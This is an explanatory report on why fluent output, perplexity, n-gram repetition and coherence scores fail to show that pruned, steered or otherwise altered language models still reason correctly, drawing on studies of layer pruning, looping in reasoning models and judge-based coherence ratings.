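# Evaluating language models for fluent text versus correct answers: why repetition and format checks do not establish reasoning

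## What fluent output can and cannot show

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes what text is likely to come next. Researchers often alter a model after training, either removing layers to make it cheaper to run or adding to its internal signals to shift its behaviour. They then have to find out what the alteration did. The quickest check is to read some output, but clean paragraphs and an answer in the right place do not show that the changed model can still reason.

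Fluent output does not establish that a model can reason. Text is fluent to the extent that it reads as grammatical, coherent and free of loops, whether or not it is true. A model can lose the ability to add two numbers and still write fluently, and its output will look much the same until someone checks the sum.

### How a model produces text

Models read and write tokens, which are often whole words but may be word fragments, digits or punctuation marks. At each position, the network gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and a decoding rule uses those probabilities to choose one. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token. Sampling draws a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, after a temperature setting sharpens or flattens them. The chosen token is added to the text and the network runs again, until it produces an end marker or reaches a limit set by the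 evaluator.

Models usually do better on multi-step problems if they write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before the answer. They generate these steps one token at a time, like any other output, and the steps become part of the input from which the network computes the answer. But it takes an experiment to determine whether the answer depends on them.

Nearly all current models are transformers, which are stacks of layers. Each token starts out as a vector (a long list of numbers). Each layer computes an update from the vectors of that token and the tokens before it, then adds the update to the token's vector. Leaving out the earlier tokens, we can write this as $h_{l+1} = h_l + f_l(h_l)$, where $h_l$ is the token's running vector at layer $l$ and $f_l$ is what the layer computes. The running vector is called the residual stream because, as *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025)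 explains, a layer adds to its input rather than replacing it. *Diversity of Transformer Layers* (Kamigaito, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) writes the final vector as the sum of the starting vector and every layer's updates. The network normalises that sum, projects it onto one score per vocabulary token, and converts the scores into probabilities with the softmax function.

If you remove or double a term in the sum, the network still produces a score for every token, so an altered model normally keeps generating text instead of stopping with an error message.

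An evaluator may have to judge any of these alterations:

- Layer pruning deletes whole layers, so that their updates never enter the stream.
- Weight pruning sets some of the numbers inside the layers to zero, or cuts out groups of them, and keeps the layers themselves.
- Steering adds a vector, multiplied by a chosen strength, to the residual stream while the model runs, and *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (2026) makes it part of the definition that the weights stay fixed.
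- Residual scaling multiplies the stream, or a layer's update to it, by a chosen factor; LayerScale, one of the designs in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1-3B* (2026), is a relative in which the model learns the factors during training.
- Layer looping applies a chosen range of layers repeatedly to the same stream, and *Inner Loop Inference for Pretrained Transformers* (2026) reports modest accuracy gains from doing this to models with no further training.

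### Formal and functional competence

Mahowald, Blank and colleagues' *Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (2023) is a standard statement of the idea that good language and good thinking can occur separately. They define formal linguistic competence as knowledge of a language's rules and statistical regularities, such as that "the dogs in my bedroom" takes "are" even though "bedroom" is next to the verb. Functional linguistic competence is the ability to use language to get things done, which draws on abilities that are not specific to language, including formal reasoning, knowledge of the world and keeping track of a situation as a story unfolds. They call inferring the second competence from the first the "good at language -> good at thought" fallacy. They trace it to a habit that serves people well with each other, since people's sentences normally reflect what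 they know and can work out.

Their evidence for the split comes from human brains. People with global aphasia lose almost all language, yet can still play chess and solve arithmetic problems. Brain imaging also shows that the areas that respond to sentences do not respond to arithmetic or logic.

The same paper's findings about models are dated. It cites GPT-3 failing at three-digit addition, and later training methods have greatly improved reasoning. But the evaluator's concern applies even to models that reason well, as long as an alteration can damage either fluency or reasoning without damaging the other.

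Formal and functional skills seem to rely on different parts of the brain, and Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) tested whether they also do so in language models in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* They studied five models on five formal and five functional tasks. For each task they searched for a circuit, the smallest part of the network that reproduces the model's behaviour on the task when everything outside it is disabled. Formal circuits shared little with functional ones, but they also shared little with one another, which is evidence against a single "language module". However, when the researchers ran one task's circuit on another task, formal circuits did better on other formal tasks than on functional ones, and the reverse was true of functional circuits. It is therefore plausible that deleting a layer could harm arithmetic without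 harming grammar, but an evaluator cannot tell in advance which layer would have this effect. The human neuroscience is also disputed, but *Large Language Models* (2023), a paper on how to talk about understanding in such systems, treats the distinction as useful whether or not one accepts its basis in the brain, and that is enough for evaluation.

### Four digits in two hundred tokens

Fluency also has a numerical stand-in, and it can fail in the same way. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts a given text. For each token, take the probability the model gave it and compute the negative natural logarithm; this is the token's loss, in units called nats. Perplexity is the exponential of the mean loss:

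$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \ln p(x_t \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{t-1})\right)$$

A perplexity of 1 means perfect prediction, and a perplexity of 2 means the model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

In an invented example, a correct solution to a maths problem is 200 tokens long, and the original model's mean loss on it is 0.50 nats. Four of the tokens are decisive digits, and the model gives each of them probability 0.98. An alteration then adds 2 nats of loss to each of those digits and leaves the loss on every other token unchanged. For comparison, the last column shows the same 8 nats spread evenly over the whole solution.

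| | Original model | 2 nats added to each of the four digits | 0.04 nats added to every token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total loss (nats) | 100 | 108 | 108 |
| Mean loss (nats) | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Perplexity | 1.65 | 1.72 | 1.72 |
| Probability of each right digit | 0.98 | 0.13 | 0.94 |
| Probability of all four | 0.92 | 0.0003 | 0.79 |

Both changed models have the same perplexity, slightly worse than the original's, but one gets all four digits right about four times in five and the other about three times in ten thousand. The bottom row assumes sampling at temperature 1, with the rest of the solution as written. Each digit adds only about 0.02 nats to the original model's total loss. Nearly all of the 100 nats comes from the other 196 tokens, where a writer could just as well have put "so" as "therefore", so perplexity on a worked solution mostly measures how predictable the phrasing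 is.

With greedy decoding, the result depends on how the remaining probability is spread over the wrong digits. If the right digit has probability 0.13 and the nine wrong digits share the rest evenly, each has just under 0.10, so the model still writes the right digit. If one wrong digit has most of the rest, the model writes that digit every time.

The problem in this example is more general. In *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026) prove a related result for a broad class of transformers copying strings of bits under greedy decoding. Suppose a model correctly and confidently copies every opening stretch of some infinite string. Then, at every sufficiently large length, there is another string that the model copies wrongly, even though its perplexities on the two strings are arbitrarily close. They tested this with Gemma 3 4B, a small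 open model from Google, on a row of 0s and the same row ending in a 1. As the rows grew longer, the two perplexities converged, while the probability of copying the final 1 fell sharply. The Gemma curves were noisy, partly because the model sometimes predicted the end of the string too early.

Another problem, besides averaging, is that perplexity rewards well-judged confidence. Suppose two more invented models answer yes-or-no questions. One is right 90% of the time and always gives its answer probability 0.99. The other is right 85% of the time and always gives its answer probability 0.85. The first has perplexity 1.60 and the second 1.53, so a researcher who chooses the model with lower perplexity gets the less accurate one.

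Low perplexity on a model's own writing is not a reliable sign that the writing is correct. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) compares models fine-tuned with and without differential privacy, a training method that limits how much any one record can influence the trained model. The models trained with differential privacy often wrote text with lower perplexity, but the model trained without it scored higher on factual accuracy across topics.

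### Four claims that "it still works" can stand for

An evaluator who reports that a changed model still works may mean any of four things, listed below from weakest to strongest with the evidence each one needs.

1. The text is not broken. This takes a measure of degenerate repetition (output stuck on the same words, phrases or ideas without progress) and also a check that the words make sense, because a pruned model in *Unlocking Structured Pruning for Reasoning Language Models via Attention-Preserving MLP Trimming* (2026) wrote incoherent fragments that its repetition detector never flagged.
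2. The answer is well formed. The evidence is the finish rate, meaning the share of responses that end on their own before the token limit, together with the parse rate, the share from which the scoring program can extract an answer.
3. The answer is correct. The evaluator compares it with a known right answer and reports answer accuracy, the share of all items that the model gets right, with unfinished and unparsed responses counting as wrong.
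4. The answer depends on the computation credited with it. This takes an answer-level causal test, in which the evaluator alters one thing (the question, a written step or an activation, that is, one of the network's internal values) and measures whether the final answer changes as predicted.

A response can be fluent without containing an answer. For example, it may restate the problem, compare two approaches and reach the token limit before giving a number.

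A well-formed answer can still be wrong, because any number can fit the required format. Charles Jin of MIT, whose work is described in *Language Models Wrestle with Gaps in Understanding* (Communications of the ACM), trained a model on programs for a simple simulated robot. About halfway through training, the model had learned the syntax of the programming language, but its programs still failed to control the robot properly. About three-quarters of the way through, it wrote correct programs for more than 90% of prompts. Pruning a trained model can also reduce correctness without much effect on fluency. In *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) found that removing certain single layers sharply cut maths and coding scores but left the quality of the text largely intact. Even a measure of correctness applies only to the items tested.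 The pruned model in *Improving the Chain-of-Thought Compressibility of Pruned Reasoning Models via Long–Short Contrastive Pruning* (2026) lost 1.9 points on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and 14.0 on the competition problems of AIME.

A correct answer does not show how the model computed it, and this gap is the hardest to notice because nothing in the output looks wrong. Prins, Punzo and colleagues (2026), in *Is my model perplexed for the right reason?*, tested for it with pairs of sentences that differ in one or a few words, such as "Katherine can't help herself" and "Katherine can't help himself". A model passes an item if it gives the correct version the lower perplexity. If it passes for the expected reason, most of the difference should fall on the pronoun. In four small open models, accuracy was uncorrelated with the share of the difference that fell on the decisive words,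 and on the pronoun task those words accounted for at most half of the difference. This evidence is only suggestive, because the pronoun "himself" may also lead the model to give the full stop after it a lower probability, in which case some of the difference on other tokens has the expected cause.

A researcher has to intervene on the model to settle a question like that. If disabling a component stops the model from recalling capital cities, the component played a part in recalling them. Hanna and colleagues give two warnings about this kind of inference. Setting an activation to zero may put the network into a state that never occurs in normal use, so that the failure comes from that state rather than from the loss of the component. A component can also be necessary for a task but far from sufficient for it.

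### What "reasoning" means here

This report uses "reasoning" in a functional sense. A model reasons about a kind of problem to the extent that its answers change correctly when the problem changes and stay the same when only the wording changes. For example, if three crates hold 12 apples each and someone takes away 5 apples, 31 are left. The answer should change to 43 if there are four crates, but it should still be 31 if the apples are replaced with pears. This definition does not require the model's internal processes to resemble a human's.

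Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis (2025), in *Illusions of reflection*, apply a standard of this sort to fluent self-criticism. They asked eight leading models of the time to invent trick questions under fixed rules, explain what was wrong with the ones that failed, and try again. Of 120 failures that the researchers could assign to a category, 97 led to a second failure of the same kind, even though the models had written advice against that fault. The exact figure is uncertain because three of the eight models also served as judges and agreed only moderately with human graders, but a repeat rate of around 80% is high enough that the finding would hold even with considerable grading error.

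Correct answers to new problems may not establish reasoning if the problems closely resemble familiar ones. Some would accept such answers as sufficient, as examiners do with students, because a model cannot have memorised the answer to a new problem and, when many answers are possible, will not often guess the right one. On this view, some process in the model must have produced the answers. The philosopher Ben Levinstein gives some support to the idea that this process can be substantial. He tells Communications of the ACM that models form rough internal pictures of parts of the world, which operate alongside shallower rules of thumb. The same article describes a model that researchers trained on New York taxi journeys. It gave usable routes, but the street map implied by its internal state contained roads that do not exist, and it produced impossible routes once the prompt included closures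 and diversions. Testing it only on new journeys of the familiar kind would not have exposed these faults.

Others hold that correct answers are little evidence of how a model reached them, even when the problems are new. In *Evaluating LLM Reasoning Beyond Correctness and CoT*, Abbasloo (2026) has a model answer a question, argue for a contradictory answer, and then reconcile the two. On GSM8K, o3 and GPT-5-chat initially score 97.1% and 96.4%. After the reconciliation, o3 still scores 93.6%, but GPT-5-chat falls to 56.2%. This shows a real difference in stability that ordinary scoring misses. It is weaker evidence of how the models reached their first answers, because a model may solve a problem properly and then give in to the opposing argument it was told to take seriously. Abbasloo grants that such scores do not certify authentic reasoning.

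How much of this dispute an evaluator must resolve depends on the claim being tested. To find out whether a pruned model can still solve word problems, the right test is new problems and altered versions of them, and how the model reaches its answers hardly matters. But no number of correct answers can establish that a looped block of layers carries out extra steps of reasoning, because the model might have reached all of them without the extra pass.

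## Checking for repetition and broken text

It makes sense to start with the claim that the text is not broken, because it is the weakest of the four and the easiest to check. The evaluator runs the original and changed models on the same prompts with the same decoding settings. A few lines of code can count degenerate repetition without an answer key, but finding text that makes no sense requires a human or machine reader.

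### Counting repeated word sequences

An n-gram is a run of $n$ consecutive tokens. The n-gram repetition of a response compares the number of different n-grams in it with the number of all its n-grams:

$$\text{repetition}_n = 1 - \frac{\text{unique } n\text{-grams}}{\text{all } n\text{-grams}}$$

*Language Model Evaluation in Open-ended Text Generation* (2021) gives the same formula under the name seq-rep-n. A common choice is $n = 4$, because shorter sequences such as "one of the" often repeat in normal text.

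The output "the answer is 12 . the answer is 12 ." has ten tokens if each word, number and full stop counts as one. These form seven 4-grams, but only five are distinct because "the answer is 12" and "answer is 12 ." each occur twice. The repetition is therefore 1 − 5/7, or 0.29. If the model writes the sentence twenty times, the output has 97 4-grams, still with five distinct, and the repetition rises to 0.95.

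The table sets this output beside two others. All three are invented.

| Output | All 4-grams | Unique 4-grams | Repetition | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the answer is 12 . the answer is 12 . | 7 | 5 | 0.29 | Yes, if the question was 7 + 5 |
| three crates of 12 make 38 apples . taking away 5 leaves 33 . | 11 | 11 | 0 | No, it should be 36 and 31 |
| monday : shop is open . tuesday : shop is open . (and so on to sunday) | 39 | 27 | 0.31 | Yes, if the shop opens every day |

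The wrong output is the only one with a perfect score of zero, and correcting its two numbers would not change that score. Pruned models do write solutions like this, and Shrestha and colleagues print one about a man whose 32 chickens each lay 6 eggs a day. The model took the right steps in the right order, but it wrote that 32 × 6 is 364 (it is 192) and that 364 × 7 is 2,448 (it is 2,548). It gave the weekly total as 2,448 eggs instead of 1,344.

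An average over all responses can hide a problem. Suppose, in another invented case, that 3% of responses loop and score 0.95 while the rest score 0.02. The mean is about 0.05, the same as if every response were slightly wordy. It is better to report the share of responses above a stated threshold, next to the same share for the original model. Reading a handful of outputs is not enough, because it can easily miss rare loops. De Negri, Sartori and colleagues found in *Detection Is Not Early Warning* (2026) that only a few percent of responses from three unaltered open models degenerated. At a true rate of 3%, someone who reads twenty responses has a 54% chance of seeing no loops.

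Some papers report distinct-n instead. *ReviewAgents* (2025), which evaluates machine-written reviews of scientific papers, defines it as unique n-grams divided by all n-grams, so for a single response it is one minus the repetition. The looping output above has a distinct-4 of 0.71. The measure comes from work on chatbots that tended to reply "I don't know" whatever the user wrote. Li, Galley and colleagues (2015) proposed a remedy in *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models*, and according to the survey *Evaluation of Text Generation* (2020), they evaluated it by counting distinct single words and word pairs. An evaluator has to state whether the count covers each response separately or all of them together, because "I don't know" contains no repeated word, and its repetition across questions only shows up in the combined count.

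Longer answers also have more chances to repeat a phrase, so the changed model's repetition score may rise just because its answers are longer than the original's. A simple remedy is to compute the score again on the same number of opening tokens from each model.

### Comparing responses with one another

Self-BLEU measures sameness between responses. It builds on BLEU, a score from machine translation that rises with the share of a text's n-grams that also occur in a set of reference texts. For Self-BLEU, each response takes a turn as the text under test and all the others serve as its references:

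$$\text{Self-BLEU}(S) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s \in S} \text{BLEU}(s,\, S \setminus \{s\})$$

A high Self-BLEU means that the responses resemble each other. A changed model that answers "31" to every question has no repetition within any response but has the highest possible Self-BLEU, at least when the evaluator counts single words.

A Self-BLEU score means little without its settings. The metric comes from *Texygen* (2018), a platform for comparing text generators, where the same model scored 0.92 with n-grams of up to two words and 0.41 with up to five. *Generative Adversarial Networks for text using word2vec intermediaries* (2019) notes that the original description leaves the number of generated sentences unclear, and uses 1,000. Larger sets tend to score higher because each added response is another place to find a match. *ReviewAgents* reverses the scale, so that higher means more varied,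 and compares variants of the same text. An evaluator should therefore compute the original model's score with the same code and interpret only the difference between the two scores.

Prompts that ask for a fixed layout also raise Self-BLEU, since every good answer then begins and ends in the same way. *Evaluation of Text Generation* also cites studies in which Self-BLEU failed to detect generators that had collapsed onto a few outputs. A grammar check does not solve this problem. *Texygen* reports that a score based on formal grammar could not separate the models it compared and tended to favour the more collapsed ones, which may have learned only a few sentence patterns.

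### Asking a judge about coherence

N-gram counts do not detect nonsense. Random words rarely form the same 4-gram twice, so gibberish scores near zero on repetition and looks very diverse on Self-BLEU. To find gibberish without reading thousands of responses, evaluators commonly have a second language model judge them against a marking scheme.

In *Mind the Performance Gap*, Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to rate coherence on a five-point scale they adapted from research on scoring written discourse. A response gets 1 if it is off-task or consists of random words, and 2 if a reader can make out some relevant ideas but no overall structure. It gets 3 if the reader can generally follow the main points, 4 if the purpose is clear with occasional confusion, and 5 if the ideas are completely clear and flow smoothly in a logical order. They prompted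 the model to rate coherence alone and return only the number.

None of the five levels includes correctness as a criterion, so the solution with 38 apples could earn a high mark. But a judge may still take off a point for a false sum because it makes the response less "logically" structured, and the coherence score would then partly reflect correctness. An evaluator can test for this by giving the judge pairs of responses that are identical except for a wrong number in one of them.

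### Where the measures come from

The loop counts come from research on open-ended writing, which has no correct answer. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) had GPT-2 Large continue the openings of web pages, producing 5,000 passages of at most 200 tokens, and varied the decoding rule. One rule, beam search, extends several partial texts in parallel and keeps the most probable ones. Given a story about unicorns in the Andes, beam search began a sentence about a scientific study and then repeated the name of a Mexican university until the text broke off. Plain sampling from the full distribution did not loop, and produced text about cattle called Bolivian Cavalleros and a professor discussing lunch with Sky News.

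Both cases used the same weights, so whether a model produces a loop or nonsense can depend on how the evaluator decodes it. A repetition count would have caught only the loop.

They also found that loops persist because each repetition of a phrase raises the probability that the model will repeat it again. This held for the vast majority of phrases they tried, including random ones. A looping text therefore has very low perplexity under the model that writes it, whereas they argue that good text should have a perplexity close to that of human writing. Their remedy, nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a chosen $p$ and draws only from those. This excludes the thousands of unlikely tokens that make plain sampling incoherent, but leaves enough choice to avoid most loops.

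In *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training*, Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019) found that with greedy decoding, an average of 43% of the n-grams in their 16-layer transformer's continuations were repeats, against 0.5% in human text. They attributed this mainly to the training objective, which rewards predicting the next token and doesn't assess whole passages. When they added a penalty for tokens that had already appeared, repetition fell sharply while perplexity stayed about the same. One version needed fewer than 1,500 extra training updates. A model's repetition score can therefore improve greatly without a matching improvement in how well it predicts human text, which is a reason not to treat the score as a measure of general ability.

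Researchers disagree about what causes loops. One account traces them to repetition in the training data, and another to copying mechanisms inside the trained network. Vera Zúñiga (2026), in *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition*, started 17 models from random pairs of tokens and followed the most probable next token each time, using only the last two as context. Many of these runs ended up repeating a single token in the Pythia models, but few or none did in the GPT-Neo models, although both families were trained on the same text. This small single-author study is observational, and its measure is not n-gram repetition. In a side result, adding nine tokens of context changed the measure across most of its range. Evaluators may therefore learn little about how a model behaves on real prompts from its tendency to loop on bare fragments.

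### Loops in reasoning models

Looping became less common as models grew and their instruction data improved, but it returned with reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of thought before answering. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) sampled 20 responses per problem from several open reasoning models on the AIME competitions of 2024 and 2025, at temperatures from 0 to 1. They counted a response as looping if some 30-gram occurred at least 20 times. Ordinary reuse of phrases will hardly ever reach that threshold.

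Every model tested looped at low temperature. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 (trained to imitate its outputs) looped in 76% of low-temperature responses, and the 32-billion-parameter version looped in 37%. The smallest OpenThinker3 model looped in 30%, while QwQ-32B, the model whose outputs it was trained on, looped in only 4%. With greedy decoding, the smallest OpenThinker3 model also looped more often on harder problems, in 51% of responses to the 20 hardest and 13% of responses to the 20 easiest.

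The gap between student and teacher led them to an explanation in terms of faulty learning. Suppose the teacher's text takes a useful next step with probability $1-p$ and restates something with probability $p$. Restating is easy to learn. The useful step is hard, and the student cannot tell it apart from $n-1$ other steps that would be useful in other situations. Standard training then leads the student to give each of the $n$ candidates probability $(1-p)/n$, while restating keeps its full $p$. Greedy decoding therefore restates whenever

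$$p > \frac{1-p}{n}.$$

With $p = 0.3$ and $n = 5$, the useful step has probability 0.14 and restating has probability 0.30. The teacher makes progress 70% of the time, but a greedy student never does. Pipis and colleagues trained small transformers on a graph puzzle with these probabilities, and the models looped in this way at low temperature.

On this account, a model can get stuck in a loop because it has not found the next step in its reasoning. Raising the temperature removes most of the loops but does not fix the underlying error. At high temperature, the OpenThinker3 students still wrote much longer responses than their teacher.

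Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026) show in *Circular Reasoning* how much the looping rate depends on the choice of problems. Their LoopBench set has 700 items in seven types that tend to trigger loops, such as long division, the Tower of Hanoi and logical paradoxes. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from R1 looped on 6.67% of AIME 2025 problems and on 62% of LoopBench. An evaluator who checks only ordinary questions could miss most of a model's tendency to loop. The closed models of 2025 did better, but Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 still looped on about 5 to 7% of LoopBench items.

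Pipis and colleagues find that larger models loop less, but Duan and colleagues report no significant correlation between size and looping. Some of the conflict may come from pooling different model families. In Duan and colleagues' results, the larger R1-distilled Qwen models loop less, with rates falling from 62% at 7 billion parameters to 50% at 32 billion, while the three Qwen3 models stay between 27% and 31%. The studies also use different decoding settings and problems. It would be unwise to use size alone to predict or excuse a changed model's loops.

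### Loops of meaning

A model can loop without repeating its wording. For example, the invented line "each pair is in order, so every word is sorted, so the letters go alphabetically" states one fact three times and repeats no 4-gram. Pipis and colleagues describe a real response that started looping this way. The task was to find the probability that the letter G appears in the last of six alphabetised pairs. The model counted the possible pairings correctly, then repeatedly derived that each word is a sorted pair, and only later began repeating one sentence word for word. When QwQ-32B continued the text from just before that final loop, also with greedy decoding, it stopped looping and made substantial progress.

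In another response, the model had to count eight-digit numbers divisible by 22. It did move forward, but on each attempt it made the same mistake in the test for divisibility by 11, reached a contradiction and started again.

Duan and colleagues looked for this pattern inside the network. They averaged the final-layer activations over each sentence and grouped sentences with similar averages into 200 clusters. The text began to cycle through the same few clusters before any sentence recurred verbatim. De Negri and colleagues provide some further support. They trained simple classifiers on the activations of three models to predict loops. In Apertus and Llama, the classifiers raised their first alarm before most loops, with a median lead of 137 to 232 tokens. In Mistral, they mostly raised it after the loop had started. Simple rules that counted repeated n-grams gave early warning little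 more often than random alarms did.

An n-gram count detects a loop late and may never detect one that keeps changing its wording. For reasoning models, it helps to also ask the judge whether the latter part of the response adds anything to the first. The evaluator should also read responses that reached the token limit without triggering the repetition threshold, since a response that repeats the same ideas in different words is likely to run that long.

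### Settings that change the result

Greedy decoding exaggerates loops. It is useful for comparing models because it removes most of the randomness, but a small shift in probabilities can push a greedy model into a loop that sampling would have avoided. If the changed model loops under greedy decoding but not at the temperature its developer recommends, the change has done less damage than the greedy run suggests. Running both models with both methods shows whether this is the case. Sampling needs several responses per prompt, and the studies above drew 10 or 20.

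Repetition penalties, by contrast, can hide a model's tendency to repeat itself. A penalty lowers the score of tokens already in the text, and n-gram blocking prevents any n-gram from occurring twice. If 4-grams are blocked, 4-gram repetition is zero regardless of the model's condition. Welleck and colleagues observe that blocking also removes repeats that occur naturally in human writing. In the shop example, it would stop the model from writing "shop is open ." on Tuesday. A penalty may also reduce accuracy in mathematics, because a solution has to repeat the numbers it works with, so it is best to switch penalties off for both models.

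A short token limit hides loops. If a passage of $q$ tokens repeats without change, a 30-gram needs $30 + 19q$ tokens to occur 20 times. At a limit of 512 tokens, a rule that requires 20 occurrences can catch only loops with a period of 25 tokens or fewer. A loop that repeats a 200-token paragraph needs 3,830 tokens. De Negri and colleagues allowed 4,096 tokens, and every degenerate response in their study reached the limit. Length alone separated those responses from healthy ones almost perfectly. Reaching the limit is therefore a useful first warning, but a long, sensible solution can reach it too, and budget forcing, which holds a model to a set amount of reasoning, deliberately changes response length.

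Some repetition is correct. Code reuses lines, tables reuse cells, and the decimal expansion of 1/7 repeats every six digits, so in a long division it may be impossible to tell from the digits alone whether the model is stuck. To handle this, De Negri and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 5 as a judge. It read every response that reached the limit, decided whether the response was really looping, and quoted the place where the loop began. Human reviewers confirmed 97 to 99% of the judge's positive verdicts but kept its starting point in only 74 to 92% of the confirmed cases. The judge is therefore reliable for counting loops but less reliable for locating them.

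### Removing one layer at a time

Shrestha and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether these measures track reasoning. They took three instruction-tuned models, Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, and removed one layer at a time, in most cases skipping layer 0 because removing it gave such poor results. They tested each version on GSM8K, HumanEval+ coding problems and XSUM news summaries, and measured 4-gram repetition and Self-BLEU in the outputs relative to the unpruned model.

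Measures of repetition and task performance sometimes agreed. Removing layer 2 from Qwen raised repetition and lowered performance, and the early and late layers generally mattered most for stable text. But in the Qwen and Llama cases mentioned earlier, maths and coding scores dropped sharply while the text hardly suffered. In Mistral, removing layer 24 sharply raised repetition scores without lowering task performance. When the researchers read the outputs, they found that the model gave a valid response and then went on rambling.

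Summaries deteriorated much less than maths or code, and mainly when the missing layer caused the text to break down generally. This is to be expected if summarising depends on the ability to write connected text and requires little exact calculation. Asking a changed model to summarise an article will therefore not reveal lost arithmetic, even though it seems a reasonable test of understanding.

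A drop on GSM8K alone could have a superficial cause, since the pruned model might still be able to add but lose track partway through a long written solution. To check this, Shrestha and colleagues gave each model 200 short problems such as "What is (7 + 5) - 6?" and looked only at the first token of the answer, restricted to the digits 0 to 9. They recorded how much the log-probability of the correct digit changed and whether it was the most likely of the ten. The model generates no text in this test, so it can't loop or ramble. In Llama, removing layers near the middle still caused large drops, at roughly the same layers as on GSM8K.

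This is good evidence that the missing layers took part in arithmetic, but weaker evidence about how much of the GSM8K loss comes from worse arithmetic. Unpruned Llama solves only about 60% of these problems when it must answer immediately, so the test measures mental arithmetic that the model can usually avoid by writing out steps. Other losses may also matter. Removing Qwen's layer 23 led to many mismatched parentheses in its code, which a 4-gram count would not detect either.

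The researchers then tested how much of the damage retraining could repair after they removed many layers, seven from Qwen and eight each from Llama and Mistral. They retrained all the remaining weights on solutions that the unpruned model had written for the GSM8K training problems. On the test problems, Llama's score rose from 0.9% to 51.5%, compared with 79.3% before pruning. Qwen's rose from 2.1% to 65.2%, compared with 89.4% before pruning. Mistral reached only 11.3%, compared with 46.1% before pruning.

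Each pruned model was retrained on more than 50,000 example solutions from its original version, which should be more than enough to learn the style, so presentation is unlikely to explain the remaining gap in recovery. Code gave a similar result. After retraining with the same method on general instructions, Qwen wrote a higher share of syntactically valid programs on HumanEval+, but the share that worked remained substantially lower.

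With a quarter of the layers removed and lighter retraining, a model could lose far more of its GSM8K score than its summarising score, or the reverse. One version of Gemma 2 2B kept 85% of its original summarising score and 7% of its original GSM8K score. One version of Llama kept 63% on GSM8K and 3% on summaries. The choice of test matters even more because pruned models can keep most of their multiple-choice scores.

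Much longer training does not necessarily close the gap. Llama-3.1-Minitron-4B-Depth is a public model that lost half its layers and then trained on about 94 billion tokens. After Shrestha and colleagues trained it further, it reached 23.9% on GSM8K, about half the original model's score. On the one-digit test, pruning had cut accuracy from 58% to 13%, little better than guessing among ten digits, and the later training did not restore it. They treat this as only suggestive because the public model's makers chose the layers and data differently than they did for their own. The makers also report better results after further stages of training that the public version did not receive, so these results do not establish that recovery is impossible.

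### When coherence and accuracy fall together

Steering gives the best case for taking fluency seriously as a warning sign. Sprejer and colleagues tested Auto Steer, a tool from the interpretability company Goodfire. Given a request such as "be humorous", it generates examples with and without the behaviour, finds internal features that distinguish them, and changes the values of those features while the model runs. The researchers applied 14 such requests to Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters while the models answered 171 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. For comparison, they also put each request in the prompt.

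Auto Steer lowered both coherence and accuracy compared with plain prompting. In the smaller model, coherence fell from 4.62 to 2.24 on the five-point scale, and accuracy fell from 66% to 46%. In the larger model, coherence fell from 4.94 to 3.89 and accuracy from 87% to 73%. Across individual responses, the correlation between coherence and accuracy was 0.302 in the smaller model and 0.307 in the larger. Responses with coherence near 1 were right 30 to 35% of the time, and those with coherence of 5 were right 70 to 90% of the time.

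That difference is large, so an evaluator who sees coherence collapse should expect accuracy to have fallen too. MMLU offers four options per question, so guessing would score about 25%, and the least coherent responses did only somewhat better. The correlation of 0.30 may understate the relationship, because scoring answers only as right or wrong limits how high the correlation can be.

However, some of the link may come from the scoring. Responses without the required answer tag were counted as wrong, and most of them were also incoherent. A model that knew the answer but failed to write it in the right place would lower both scores. The judge may also have marked down some responses for faulty logic. Neither problem is likely to explain the whole effect, but the figures do not show how much they contribute. The study also used only one steering strength, the vendor's default, which was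 evidently high enough to make much of the text incoherent. Weaker steering might reduce accuracy while leaving the prose intact, or it might harm neither.

Without steering, the smaller Llama scored 4.57 for coherence and 64% for accuracy, and the larger one scored 4.95 and 86%. The judge rated both models' text as almost perfectly coherent, yet the smaller model made well over twice as many mistakes. Near the top of the scale, coherence no longer separates a good model from a mediocre one, and most changed models that "still work" will score in that range.

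These results are compatible with those from layer pruning. A large disturbance tends to reduce both coherence and accuracy, while a small one, such as the loss of a single layer, can break arithmetic but leave the prose fluent. The correlation that Sprejer and colleagues report is therefore mainly useful for detecting heavy damage. They claim that a loss of coherence "directly predicts" a loss of reasoning, which is fair for groups of badly broken responses but too strong for a single response that reads well.

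### Human readers and imitated style

An early case suggests that human readers can also miss what a small judge model misses. In 2023 several groups tried to build cheap rivals to ChatGPT by training open models on its outputs. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) found that this training improved the open models' style, persona and ability to follow instructions, but did much less for factual accuracy, coding and problem solving. Crowd workers who compared the outputs had trouble seeing the clear gaps that remained between these models and ChatGPT.

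These models were undamaged, but they had learned the style of a stronger system without most of its ability. The same thing can happen when an evaluator prunes a model and then retrains it on the original's answers. The training restores style before ability, or at least more easily, and readers will tend to trust the result. The models in that study are old, and stronger base models may gain more from imitation, but readers who don't work out the answer themselves still have little to go on except how it sounds.

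### What a failed check and a passed check tell

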